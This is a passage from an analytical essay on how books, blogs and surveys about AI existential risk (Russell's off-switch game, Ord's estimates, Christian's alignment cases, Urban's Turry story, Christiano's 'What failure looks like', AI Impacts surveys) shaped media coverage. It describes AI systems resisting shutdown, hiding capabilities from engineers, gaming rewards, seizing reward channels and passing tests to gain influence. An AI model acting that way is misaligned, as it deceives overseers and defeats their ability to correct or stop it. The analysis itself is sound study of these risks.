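1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell meant these principles as guidelines for the people who design machines, not as rules to program into them. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. The machine must be uncertain about these preferences and give at least a small probability to every one that is logically possible.

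### The off-switch calculation

To explain why uncertainty should help, Russell gives an example, which Neth repeats, of a robot assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. The robot doesn't know how much she would like the hotel, so it treats the booking's value to her as equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. It can book at once, switch itself off, or propose the booking and let her decide. If she says no, it does nothing.

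- Book at once: the average of −40 and +60, which is +10.
- Switch itself off: 0.
- Let her decide: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = +18.

In the last line, six-tenths of the range lies above zero, so there is a 60% chance that she wants the hotel, and in those cases it is worth 30 to her on average. In the other 40% she refuses and nothing happens. The robot gains 8 by asking, because it avoids bookings she would not have wanted, which would have lost her 20 on average (0.4 × 20 = 8). Since it is trying to maximise her satisfaction, it has a reason to leave the switch working.

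Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. If the human is rational, asking is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The advantage over the best alternative is

gain = the smaller of (chance it is good × average benefit if good) and (chance it is bad × average harm if bad)

In the hotel example these are 18 and 8, so the gain is 8. A very confident robot still gains by asking, but less. If it believes the booking is worth between −10 and +90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, a gain of 0.5.

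This assumes a rational human, meaning one who approves the action exactly when it would be good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves give a case where nobody should assume this. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the toddler an off-switch, because the car's estimate of what it should do is fairly accurate and the toddler doesn't know what it should do.

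Adults also make mistakes or lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves. Neth takes the confident robot and supposes that its owner gives the wrong answer with some small probability *e*. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41*e*, which falls below the 40 for booking at once when *e* exceeds about 1.2%. In Russell's original example, asking is worth 18 − 26*e* against 10, so the owner would have to be wrong about 31% of the time before the robot did better by ignoring her. The more confident the robot is, the less owner error it takes to remove its incentive to ask, and a confident robot can be wrong. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that was sure enough of such a plan, and slightly unsure whether people would answer truthfully, would carry it out without asking.

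The calculation also requires the robot to be uncertain about what its owner wants. A robot that thinks it knows exactly what she wants has no reason to defer to her unless it believes she never errs, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants can't choose useful things to propose.

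The robot also has to be uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a system that is properly unsure about one aspect of what people want but has a 10% chance of a programming error elsewhere, a plus sign where there should be a minus. In half of the faulty cases, the error makes the system ignore the order to shut down, for a loss of 50. These cases alone lower the average result by 2.5, which is more than the 2 that anyone can win in the game. Carey points out that people want a shutdown button for the occasions when everything else has failed. Hard-wiring the system to obey the button makes the average result positive again, unless the system can get around the button.

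Russell's demand that the machine give some probability to every possible preference seems to answer this, since it rules out no preference in advance. But Carey had already objected that reasoning about all possible values takes far too much computation, so programmers would have to use shortcuts, which could contain mistakes. Neth similarly argues that although the theorem was attractive because nobody knows how to write down the correct objective, the correct starting probabilities may be just as hard to write down.

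There is a less obvious assumption, that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped it, and Russell was again a co-author. In their example, an assistant program has some code for deleting files and can see whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system. Only the human knows which version she is running. The four combinations are equally likely, with these results if the code runs:

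| | Old-version code | New-version code |
|---|---|---|
| Human has old version | +3 | −5 |
| Human has new version | −1 | +5 |

If the program always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse when she has the old version and agree when she has the new one, for an average of +1. The average rises to +1.75 if the program runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, because old-version code can do little harm, whereas new-version code would crash an old computer. The program therefore acts without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and it has exactly the same goal as she does. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the program defer less.

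Despite these objections, Russell is right that a machine that might be wrong about what people want has some reason to accept correction. But the proofs don't guarantee that it will, because they need conditions that designers can't count on. Neth adds that nothing in the transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected value, so it is unclear whether the theorem applies to these chatbots. Newspapers could also explain the problem more easily than the solution, because the problem fitted into one sentence about coffee and the solution took a page of arithmetic.

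### The Reith Lectures

Russell already had the standing to be quoted as a scientist rather than as the author of a popular book. Bennett School's *Stuart Russell* lists a fellowship of the Royal Society, an OBE in 2021 and the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Also in 2021, the BBC chose him to give the Reith Lectures, a radio series it began in 1948. He was the first computer scientist to give them, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he directs at Berkeley.

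The BBC broadcast the first of Russell's four lectures, "The biggest event in human history", on 1 December 2021. The next two were on weapons and work. *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary on a socialist website, shows that he explained the standard model in the opening lecture and called machine consciousness irrelevant. It also highlights his comparison of corporations to profit-maximising algorithms, in which he thought it silly to blame the corporations because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". A socialist reader could use that argument without caring about superintelligence. The final lecture, on how people can keep control of increasingly capable systems, went out on 22 December, as UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021) had announced.

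On the day of the first broadcast, McCarty (2021), in *2021 BBC Reith Lectures on AI*, told a mailing list for humanities scholars that Russell's lectures could be downloaded with transcripts. The transcripts were probably more useful to reporters than his book, because they were free and a reporter could find a usable sentence in a minute. Being chosen by the BBC also gave him credibility. The New Statesman's reviewer found the lectures "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying". A World Economic Forum podcast, whose transcript appears in eTrade for all's *The promises and perils of AI*, introduced Russell as one of the world's foremost experts on AI and linked to the lectures. By the end of 2021, British journalists and officials could easily hear his argument from him, though it is unknown how many did.

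### The Precipice: a number for the whole risk

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. AI is one of several risks it covers, along with asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The definition covers extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia they can never escape. A war that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

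He then does what Bostrom had not done in *Superintelligence* and gives his own probability for each risk over the next hundred years.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
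| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord's figures are degrees of belief, the odds he personally considers right after reviewing the evidence. They cannot be frequencies, because there are no past cases of AI destroying humanity's potential to count. He warns readers not to treat them as precise or completely objective, and writes that "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude". They also allow for the possibility that humanity will take the risks seriously and act on them, so they are not forecasts of what happens if everyone carries on as before. In a 2020 interview he split the AI estimate into two judgments. He saw roughly an even chance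 that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a one in five chance that humanity would not come through it.

AI accounts for roughly half of Ord's "one in six", so a reader who rejects his AI estimate should also reject the total. If one treats the risks as independent and combines the rows of the table, the total is about 18% with AI and about 9% without it. Dividing 1/10 by 1/6 gives AI a share of 60%, which is slightly too high because Ord has rounded his numbers and more than one catastrophe could be on its way in the same century.

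Critics worried that people would treat a number such as 1 in 10 as a measurement. Even admirers of the book feared that readers would anchor on Ord's figures, starting from his number and adjusting too little. Nobody can check the estimate, because someone who said 1 in 10 and someone who said 1 in 1,000 would both expect the century to end well. Ord points out that the total depends heavily on the few largest estimates, which are among the least well understood.

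He argued that leaving out the numbers would be worse. A phrase like "a serious risk" may mean 1% to its author and 30% to a reader, and neither will notice the misunderstanding. People also need some idea of relative size to divide money and attention between risks, since one may be a hundred times greater than another. He was also wary of exaggeration, which he thought made it harder for people to recognise careful analysis.

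This defence works better for some comparisons than for others. Ord's estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, so he could be wrong by a factor of ten and AI would still be the larger risk. But it is only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, a difference well within the error he allows for. The claim that AI is the greatest existential risk is therefore much less secure than the table makes it look. And since Ord claims only the right order of magnitude, nobody can use his 1 in 10 to refute an estimate of 1 in 20.

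Reporters began using Ord's 1 in 6 estimate straight away. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (April 2020) puts it in the headline with the hundred-year period and the phrase "existential catastrophe", which is more careful than many headlines about *Superintelligence* had been. The article also explains that disasters which kill billions are probably more likely than disasters which end everything. But it describes Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war as the chance of nuclear war "ending humanity", when his figure includes futures in which people survive. Anybody who repeats "a one in six chance of extinction" makes the same mistake with the overall figure, which can help show that they took the number from an article rather than from the book.

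One in six is also the chance of losing at Russian roulette, so readers could picture it without knowing any statistics. The coronavirus pandemic prevented Ord from touring to promote the book, but it also gave editors a reason to want an expert on global catastrophes. In 2020 they asked him more about diseases than about machines. By 2023 he was well known for his work on catastrophic risk, and some officials had already drawn on it.

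### The Alignment Problem: bias and runaway goals under one name

Brian Christian, a writer who studied computer science, told Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, that *The Alignment Problem* was based on four years of research. The book starts with systems that had already caused trouble. Chestnut (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the early chapters mostly cover models that learn from data people supply and then make predictions about the general population.

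One of these is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked Black people as high risk almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims were right, and a small invented example shows how that can happen.

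Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 people in group B. A program flags 40 people in group A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 16 in group B, of whom 12 reoffend. In both groups, a flagged person has a 75% chance of reoffending, and the program catches 60% of reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that no imperfect program can equalise all three measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. *The Alignment Problem, by Brian Christian*, an online summary of the book, accordingly treats the dispute over such programs as a conflict of values rather than an error in anyone's analysis.

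Christian also discusses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that a program works out from the words that tend to appear nearby. This lets people add and subtract meanings. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". But "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "nurse", because the program had picked up the habits of the people who wrote its training text.

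Shah, who summarised the book for a newsletter on alignment research, lists several more such cases. In one of them, a neural network concluded that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the hospital data was real. Doctors gave asthmatic patients with pneumonia more intensive care, and so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have sent home the people who most needed that care. In another, photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. (A search of news articles for "gorilla" will therefore find this case as well as Russell's problem.)

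Christian then turns to systems that learn by pursuing rewards, including a program that OpenAI researchers trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. They wanted it to win the race but rewarded it for points, which boats collect by hitting targets along the course. The program found a small harbour where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, on fire and crashing into things, without finishing the race. It scored more points than human players usually did. Christian describes the mistake as rewarding A while hoping for B, a phrase from a 1975 paper about managers and employees.

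Christian uses the word "alignment" for all of these failures. In each case people wanted one thing and the machine's training led it to do another. He then turns to Russell's work on uncertainty and to the risks of far more capable systems. Publishers Weekly describes his subject as the difficulty of making models that "capture our norms and values". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were already writing about the "value alignment problem" in 2016, but Christian showed general readers how the failure in a Florida courtroom was connected to the risk of a machine that nobody can stop.

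These cases are connected, but more loosely than their shared name suggests. OpenAI's researchers knew exactly what they wanted the boat to do but wrote a reward that didn't match it. With COMPAS, people disagreed about what fairness required, and describing their wishes better could not have satisfied all of them at once. The word embedding imitated human writing, as its makers had asked. None of these systems resisted correction. The researchers could stop the boat at any time, so it is good evidence that rewards go wrong but doesn't show what a system would do to protect a wrong reward. The argument that a system would resist correction still rests on the reasoning in Bostrom and Russell.

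Using "alignment" for both software bias and extinction risk could help reporters. An editor who thought extinction too fanciful might still run a story about biased software, and the reporter could raise the larger worry in the last few paragraphs. The shared name also made promises harder to interpret, because an official who promised to work on "alignment" in 2023 might have meant fairer lending decisions, the survival of humanity, or both.

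Christian worked as a journalist would. According to a review for forensic psychiatrists, also titled "The Alignment Problem", the book came out of hundreds of conversations with experts. It quotes many named researchers on what surprised them. The boat story, for example, is told through Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later head of the AI company Anthropic. A reporter new to the subject could get a scene, an explanation and a researcher to interview from a single chapter.

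The book also won over people who might have been hostile. *Book review* describes a reader who started with an axe to grind but kept noticing omissions and then finding that Christian dealt with them a few pages later. Similarly, a commenter wrote pages of notes on the case for the COMPAS software before reaching Christian's own account of it. Cathy O'Neil, who criticised harmful algorithms in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, praised the book before publication. Christian's website quotes Russell, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and the prominent *New York Times* journalist Ezra Klein, who called it the best book he had read on AI's key technical and moral questions.

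In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Christian recalled sceptics in 2017 and 2018 who said "call me when AI can tell me what the word 'it' means" in a given sentence. He said AI could now do that, and jokingly asked whether people could call those sceptics.

### What each book offered a reporter

| Book | Term | Comparison | Figure | Voice |
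|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Life 3.0* | Life 3.0 | people kept as zoo animals | none widely quoted | a physicist with an institute |
| *Human Compatible* | standard model, gorilla problem | King Midas, the coffee robot | none for catastrophe | a leading AI researcher |
| *The Precipice* | existential risk | Russian roulette | 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 6 in total | a philosopher of catastrophic risk |
| *The Alignment Problem* | alignment | the boat race, COMPAS | none for catastrophe | a writer, and the researchers he interviewed |

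Of these four books, only Ord's *The Precipice* gave reporters a numerical estimate of the risk from AI. His figures are also the easiest to trace, provided the article includes the hundred-year period and the total existential risk alongside the estimate for AI. Russell offered the best comparisons, but some are stronger evidence than others that a writer drew on his work. A writer could have thought of Midas independently, but the example of a machine that resists being switched off because it has yet to fetch the coffee almost certainly comes from Russell.

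Terms are less helpful for tracing the books' influence, because Bostrom and others had used "existential risk" for years before Ord, and researchers had used "alignment" before Christian. Tegmark's own term, "Life 3.0", does not seem to have caught on outside discussions of his book, so its use elsewhere would be good evidence that someone had drawn on it.

The authors were also useful to reporters in different ways. A reporter who wanted to hear from someone who builds AI that people in the field are worried could quote Russell, but not Ord or Bostrom. Christian probably more often led reporters to other people. A reporter who found an interviewee in *The Alignment Problem* would have named that person in the article and had no particular reason to mention the book.

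## 2015 to 2022: web explainers, forum essays and a survey of researchers

A reporter with only an hour to spare could find most of these books' arguments online for free. The best-known explainer was *The AI Revolution*, which the blogger Tim Urban (2015) published in two illustrated parts on his website, Wait But Why. The first part appeared on 22 January and had been shared 22,000 times on social media by the time he published the second. That June, Melody Guan (2015) recommended the series on the Future of Life Institute's website as a "perfect primer for the layperson". According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, the blog's fans included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

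### Bostrom in stick figures

The second part of Tim Urban's 2015 essay on Wait But Why takes most of its argument about danger from Bostrom, and credits him. Urban retells the fable of the sparrows, quotes the passage about children playing with a bomb, and repeats the examples of an AI that makes people happy by putting electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres or makes them smile by paralysing their faces. A reporter who used any of these in 2023 could have taken it from Urban's essay without reading *Superintelligence*.

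Urban replaces the paperclips with Turry, a machine with a robotic arm that a small company builds to handwrite marketing notes. Its goal is to write and test as many notes as possible, as quickly as possible. Turry becomes much cleverer, hides this from the engineers and asks them for more samples of casual English. They connect it to the internet for an hour to collect them, as Turry predicted. A month later everyone on Earth dies of poison gas from tiny robots, and Turry covers the planet with stacks of paper that read "We love our customers." The story illustrates the treacherous turn, which the paperclip example leaves out. A reporter who mentioned Turry had almost certainly read Urban.

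Urban made some of Bostrom's claims sound more certain. He wrote that Bostrom considered a fast transition to superintelligence the most likely one, but Bostrom wrote only that a fast or moderate transition was likely enough to deserve attention. Urban also presented his own guess as an expert forecast. In a 2013 survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Bostrom and Müller hadn't asked when that chance would reach 50%, so Urban guessed twenty years, roughly a linear interpolation between the two answers, and arrived at 2060. He explained that this was a guess, but later in the essay he wrote that "the median expert put that moment at 2060", and anyone who copied that sentence would have mistaken his estimate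 for a survey result.

Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. His *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015) broadly agreed with Urban but corrected dozens of details. Urban had said that an AI system's motivation is whatever its makers programmed. Muehlhauser replied that most AI programs had no overall goal, and that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, seemed to follow a long list of rules. Urban had also imagined a machine becoming 170,000 times more intelligent than a human in ninety minutes. Muehlhauser pointed out that learning often means waiting for slow events in the physical world, and that even a one-second experiment is slow for such a machine. Bostrom's critics also disputed fixed goals and rapid improvement, so Urban gave his readers the weakest parts of the argument with fewer of the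 doubts.

Robert Miles commented under Muehlhauser's reply that Urban had come much closer than almost anyone else writing for that audience. Miles explained the same ideas in YouTube videos, first on Computerphile and later on his own channel. In a 2017 video he made the same point as Russell's coffee robot example, imagining a robot that is about to crush a baby on its way to make tea and fights off anyone who reaches for its stop button. A second video covered Russell's proposed solution.

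### Piper's nine questions

The news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* on 21 December 2018. Piper answered nine questions a sceptical reader might ask, including how AI could wipe people out and why nobody could just switch it off. In her main scenario, a system has to estimate a number with high confidence. It concludes that more computers would make it more confident, and that killing everyone would free up the computers. The scenario resembles Bostrom's example of a machine that keeps recounting its paperclips, but is much shorter.

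Piper opened with Stephen Hawking, Musk and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, then mentioned sceptics who thought advanced AI was too distant to worry about. She also quoted Russell and his colleague Rosie Campbell. Their centre at Berkeley, CHAI (2018), announced this the same day under the headline "CHAI Influences Vox Article". As in the arrangement Gandy described, the experts supplied the explanation and Vox published it to its readers.

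The explainer's wording changed after publication. In the copy that a blog called TheWAY (2018) posted six days later, researchers believe that carelessly deployed AI "could end all life on earth". In a later copy, AI could permanently cut off human civilisation from a good future. The early version claims more than human extinction, since it includes all other species. The later one is close to Ord's definition of an existential risk. A reporter who paraphrased Piper could have repeated either claim. By November 2020 the explainer was also in the EA Handbook (2020), an introductory course for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good.

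### A slower way to lose control

On 17 March 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) on LessWrong, a forum whose members had discussed AI risk for years. He thought an AI catastrophe would probably not take the form of a single malicious machine surprising its makers.

The first part of *What failure looks like* argues that trial and error works only when people can measure the results quickly. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep whatever works. It can't use that method to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it helps most with goals that people can measure.

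One of Christiano's examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 1,000 crimes a month and victims report half of them. The police could prevent 100 crimes, which would lower the number of reports from 500 to 450. Or they could make reporting so tedious that only 40% of victims bother, which would lower the number of reports to 400 but prevent no crimes. A system that searches for the lowest number of reports will choose the second option.

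Christiano expects similar results elsewhere. Companies would make profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and investors would have advisers who persuade them that their money is changing the world. For a while people would notice these problems and fix them with better measures or new restrictions. But as the economy became too complicated for people to reason about, they would need machines to fix the problems, and those machines would also pursue something measurable. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really would be getting richer, so well-informed people could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong.

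In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not simply take back the work they had delegated to AI systems. Once they had delegated it to the equivalent of 100 billion employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems would be strong enough to stop them.

The second part of the essay is about systems that seek influence for themselves. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. Training would therefore not remove such a system, and neither would a test for good behaviour, since passing the test is another way to gain influence.

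Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce such a system. It might happen often because many different goals give a system reason to seek influence (instrumental convergence), while the goal its makers intend is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes a system in small steps, so the system might already be doing roughly what people want before it is clever enough to benefit from scheming. This only partly reassured Christiano, because if the system still understood the goal imperfectly at that point, a little more influence-seeking could raise its score just as well as a better understanding would.

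Such systems would mostly make themselves useful, but now and then one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears. If people dealt well with the small failures, they might never get a medium-sized one as a warning. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could make several systems fail at once, and each failure would push others into conditions they weren't trained for. Christiano also describes a version with no visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

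Robin Hanson's objection to Bostrom has little force against this route to loss of control, which doesn't require a single project far ahead of its rivals or a sudden jump in intelligence. Nobody has to give a machine a foolish goal either, because the dangerous one emerges in training. But people would have to hand over a great deal of control to machines before becoming alarmed, and influence-seeking would have to be common. Christiano had no measurements of either. Companies manipulated customers and regulators long before machine learning, and governments have sometimes stopped them. Christiano predicted that governments would eventually lose this ability, but nobody could check that in 2019.

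Readers complained that the essay had few concrete details, and it has no image as handy as the paperclips. Christiano called its two endings "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang", but both phrases come from T. S. Eliot, so a journalist who used them had not necessarily read Christiano. Officials may have found the essay easier to use than reporters did, because it is about police forces, companies and armies. The British government cited it in 2023, along with work by Holden Karnofsky.

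### Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a series called "The Most Important Century" on his blog Cold Takes in 2021. He argued that AI able to automate scientific research could speed up progress so much that this century might matter more than any other. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

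In a 2022 post called "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", Karnofsky argued that machines no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, and that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. His argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, which is disputed, but the copies would still have to share a goal and work together toward it. In many of his posts, Karnofsky didn't claim to present new ideas, and in 2023 he acknowledged that one post relied heavily on conversations with Christiano and others. Someone who cites Karnofsky may therefore be using Christiano's ideas without knowing it.

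At the end of August 2022, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published its longest problem profile, on existential risk from AI. Benjamin Hilton wrote it for people who knew the website but were new to effective altruism. He put the risk at around 10% over the next hundred years and estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce it. The profile describes one catastrophe caused by "getting what you measure", as in Christiano's essay, and another caused by a single extremely advanced AI, as in Bostrom's book. In the audio version, the first of these descriptions starts after almost 69 minutes. 80,000 Hours later replaced the profile with one on power-seeking AI (Qureshi, 2025).

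Hilton's 10% makes it harder to trace where a borrowed figure came from, because Ord had also given 1 in 10 for the same period. A survey earlier that August had produced two more figures of 10%, though neither meant quite the same thing as Hilton's.

### What the 2022 survey asked

The survey came from AI Impacts, the research group of Katja Grace, who had led the online reading group on *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) was largely a repeat of a survey from 2016. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, 738 of them replied, some only in part, for a response rate of 17%. (The UK discussion paper gives 734 respondents, which leaves the rate unchanged.)

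The best-known result comes from a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that it would exist at some point and say how "positive or negative" they expected its overall impact to be "on humanity, in the long run". They divided 100% among five outcomes. The best was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median probability for the worst outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016, while the mean rose from 9% to 14%. About 48% of respondents gave that outcome at least 10%, and 25% gave it 0%.

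AI Impacts also asked some respondents one of two more direct questions. The first was what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or some "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The second was what probability they put on the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median answer was 10%.

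These answers can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, so no respondent contradicted themselves. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be due to chance or to people's tendency to find a specific story more probable than a vague one.

The questionnaire also included an argument by Russell that referred to the genie and King Midas. Of the respondents, 58% said the problem it described was very important or among the most important in the field, but only 27% thought it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. They answered four months before ChatGPT was released, so the events of 2023 can't have been the only reason researchers took the argument seriously.

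### "About half" and "10%"

Newspaper columnists were soon repeating the 48% result. It is easy to shorten it to "researchers think there is a 10% chance of extinction", which is a different claim. Here is an invented group of 100 researchers whose answers match the survey's main results:

| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who give this answer | 25 | 15 | 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

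In this group, 48 people answer 10% or more. The median answer is 5%, and the mean is 14% because a few people give very high answers. Only 24 people answer exactly 10%, fewer than answer 0%, so the headline "a quarter of researchers see no risk" would be as accurate as "half see a risk of at least 10%".

The shortened version also drops the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. It equates "extremely bad" with extinction, but the question gave extinction only as an example, and a respondent might have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship.

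In March 2023, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) charted every respondent's answer. The chart was a good reply to the objection that the median hid disagreement, but it couldn't show the views of people who had not taken the survey.

### The missing 83%

If *q* is the share of non-respondents who would have given at least 10%, then the share among everyone AI Impacts contacted is roughly

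0.17 × 48% + 0.83 × *q*

If the non-respondents were as worried as the respondents, the result stays at 48%. If they were half as likely to answer 10% or more, it falls to 28%. It would be 8% if none of them would have given such an answer, and 91% if all of them would have. Nothing suggests that either extreme is true, but the survey doesn't show where between them the real figure lies.

The bias could go in either direction. People who worry about AI may be keener to answer questions about it, and people who find the subject silly may give up. But AI Impacts described its questionnaire as a study of "progress in artificial intelligence" that would take about 15 minutes, which should have attracted people with all sorts of views. It also asked for "best guesses", so the answers are quick opinions rather than research findings.

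AI Impacts put the anonymised data online, and readers found that only 149 people had answered the direct question about extinction and only 162 had answered the one about control. One reader thought it unfair to present the medians for those questions beside the survey's total of 738 responses. That is a reasonable complaint about presentation, but the counts were lower because AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions, not because the other respondents refused to answer. The smaller samples do make the results less precise. For a share near one half, the usual margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 162 answers and 4 with 738.

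### The survey after ChatGPT

AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents who had published in six leading venues. To reduce non-response bias, Grace and her colleagues paid participants and told them little about the content before they agreed to take part. Even so, only about 15% of those contacted responded.

The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was again 5%, including when the question set a limit of a hundred years. IFLScience, a popular science site, wrongly called this figure the mean. In the 2022 survey, the median was 5% but the mean was 14%.

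Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Although 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A newspaper that sorted researchers into optimists and doomsayers would therefore have put many of them in both groups.

Wording had an even larger effect on the forecasts of when AI would arrive. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, which is nearly the same achievement, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later.

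The first of these dates was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But on the original question about long-run impact, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, down from 48% before ChatGPT. The later survey covered more venues, which makes the two groups hard to compare, so the drop may not mean that anyone had become less worried.

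## November 2022 to March 2023: the first stories and the pause letter

In ChatGPT's first few weeks, most stories about it were about a clever chatbot and the pupils who might cheat with it. Politicians were trying it out too. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), a transcript of its hearing on 25 January, opens with the chairman, Greg Clark, reading out three questions that ChatGPT had written for an inquiry into regulating AI. They covered ethics, jobs and the balance between innovation and safety, and were so close to the committee's own that the clerks thought ChatGPT had probably drawn on the inquiry's terms of reference. It almost certainly hadn't, because the committee launched the inquiry in October 2022 and ChatGPT's training text stopped in 2021. The questions were similar because most people would ask about those subjects.

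### "It could kill everyone"

The first witnesses were Maike Osborne (Michael in the transcript), a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there. Most of the first 27 questions were about definitions, biased software, policing and jobs. Then the MP Tracey Crouch asked what risks AI poses to its users and to people who encounter it in everyday life. Cohen said that superhuman AI carried a different class of risk, "which is that it could kill everyone".

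He explained this with animals. A dog that gets treats for good behaviour will learn to behave well, unless it finds the treat cupboard. A bear trained the same way would probably take the whole bag of treats. Developers train AI systems in a broadly similar way, with positive feedback. A weak system can get that feedback only by doing what people want, but a strong enough one could take over whatever delivers it. It would then put as much energy as possible into keeping control of the feedback, leaving none for people.

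Cohen had already made this argument in a 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, written with Osborne and Marcus Hutter, so he did not need a popular book for it. Some of the other answers were closer to the books. When the MP Stephen Metcalfe asked whether people could just pull the plug, Cohen replied that a much smarter system would avoid raising any red flags while people could still shut it down, and that running tests would not help much. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, a term Cohen did not use. Cohen also told the story of Rutherford and Szilard, which Russell had used in 2015 to answer the same complaint, that the danger was too far off to discuss. Osborne compared humanity's prospects to those of the dodo, where Bostrom and Russell had used gorillas. To show how a reward can go wrong, Osborne described a dog in Paris in 1908 that got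 steak for rescuing children from the Seine and began pushing children in.

Neither the two witnesses nor the MPs named a book. The Rutherford story is the best match, because it pairs the same two physicists with the same objection, but it is also well-known history. Osborne could have heard such arguments directly from Bostrom and Russell, since a Future of Life Institute event page lists him as a speaker alongside them.

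### What the headlines kept

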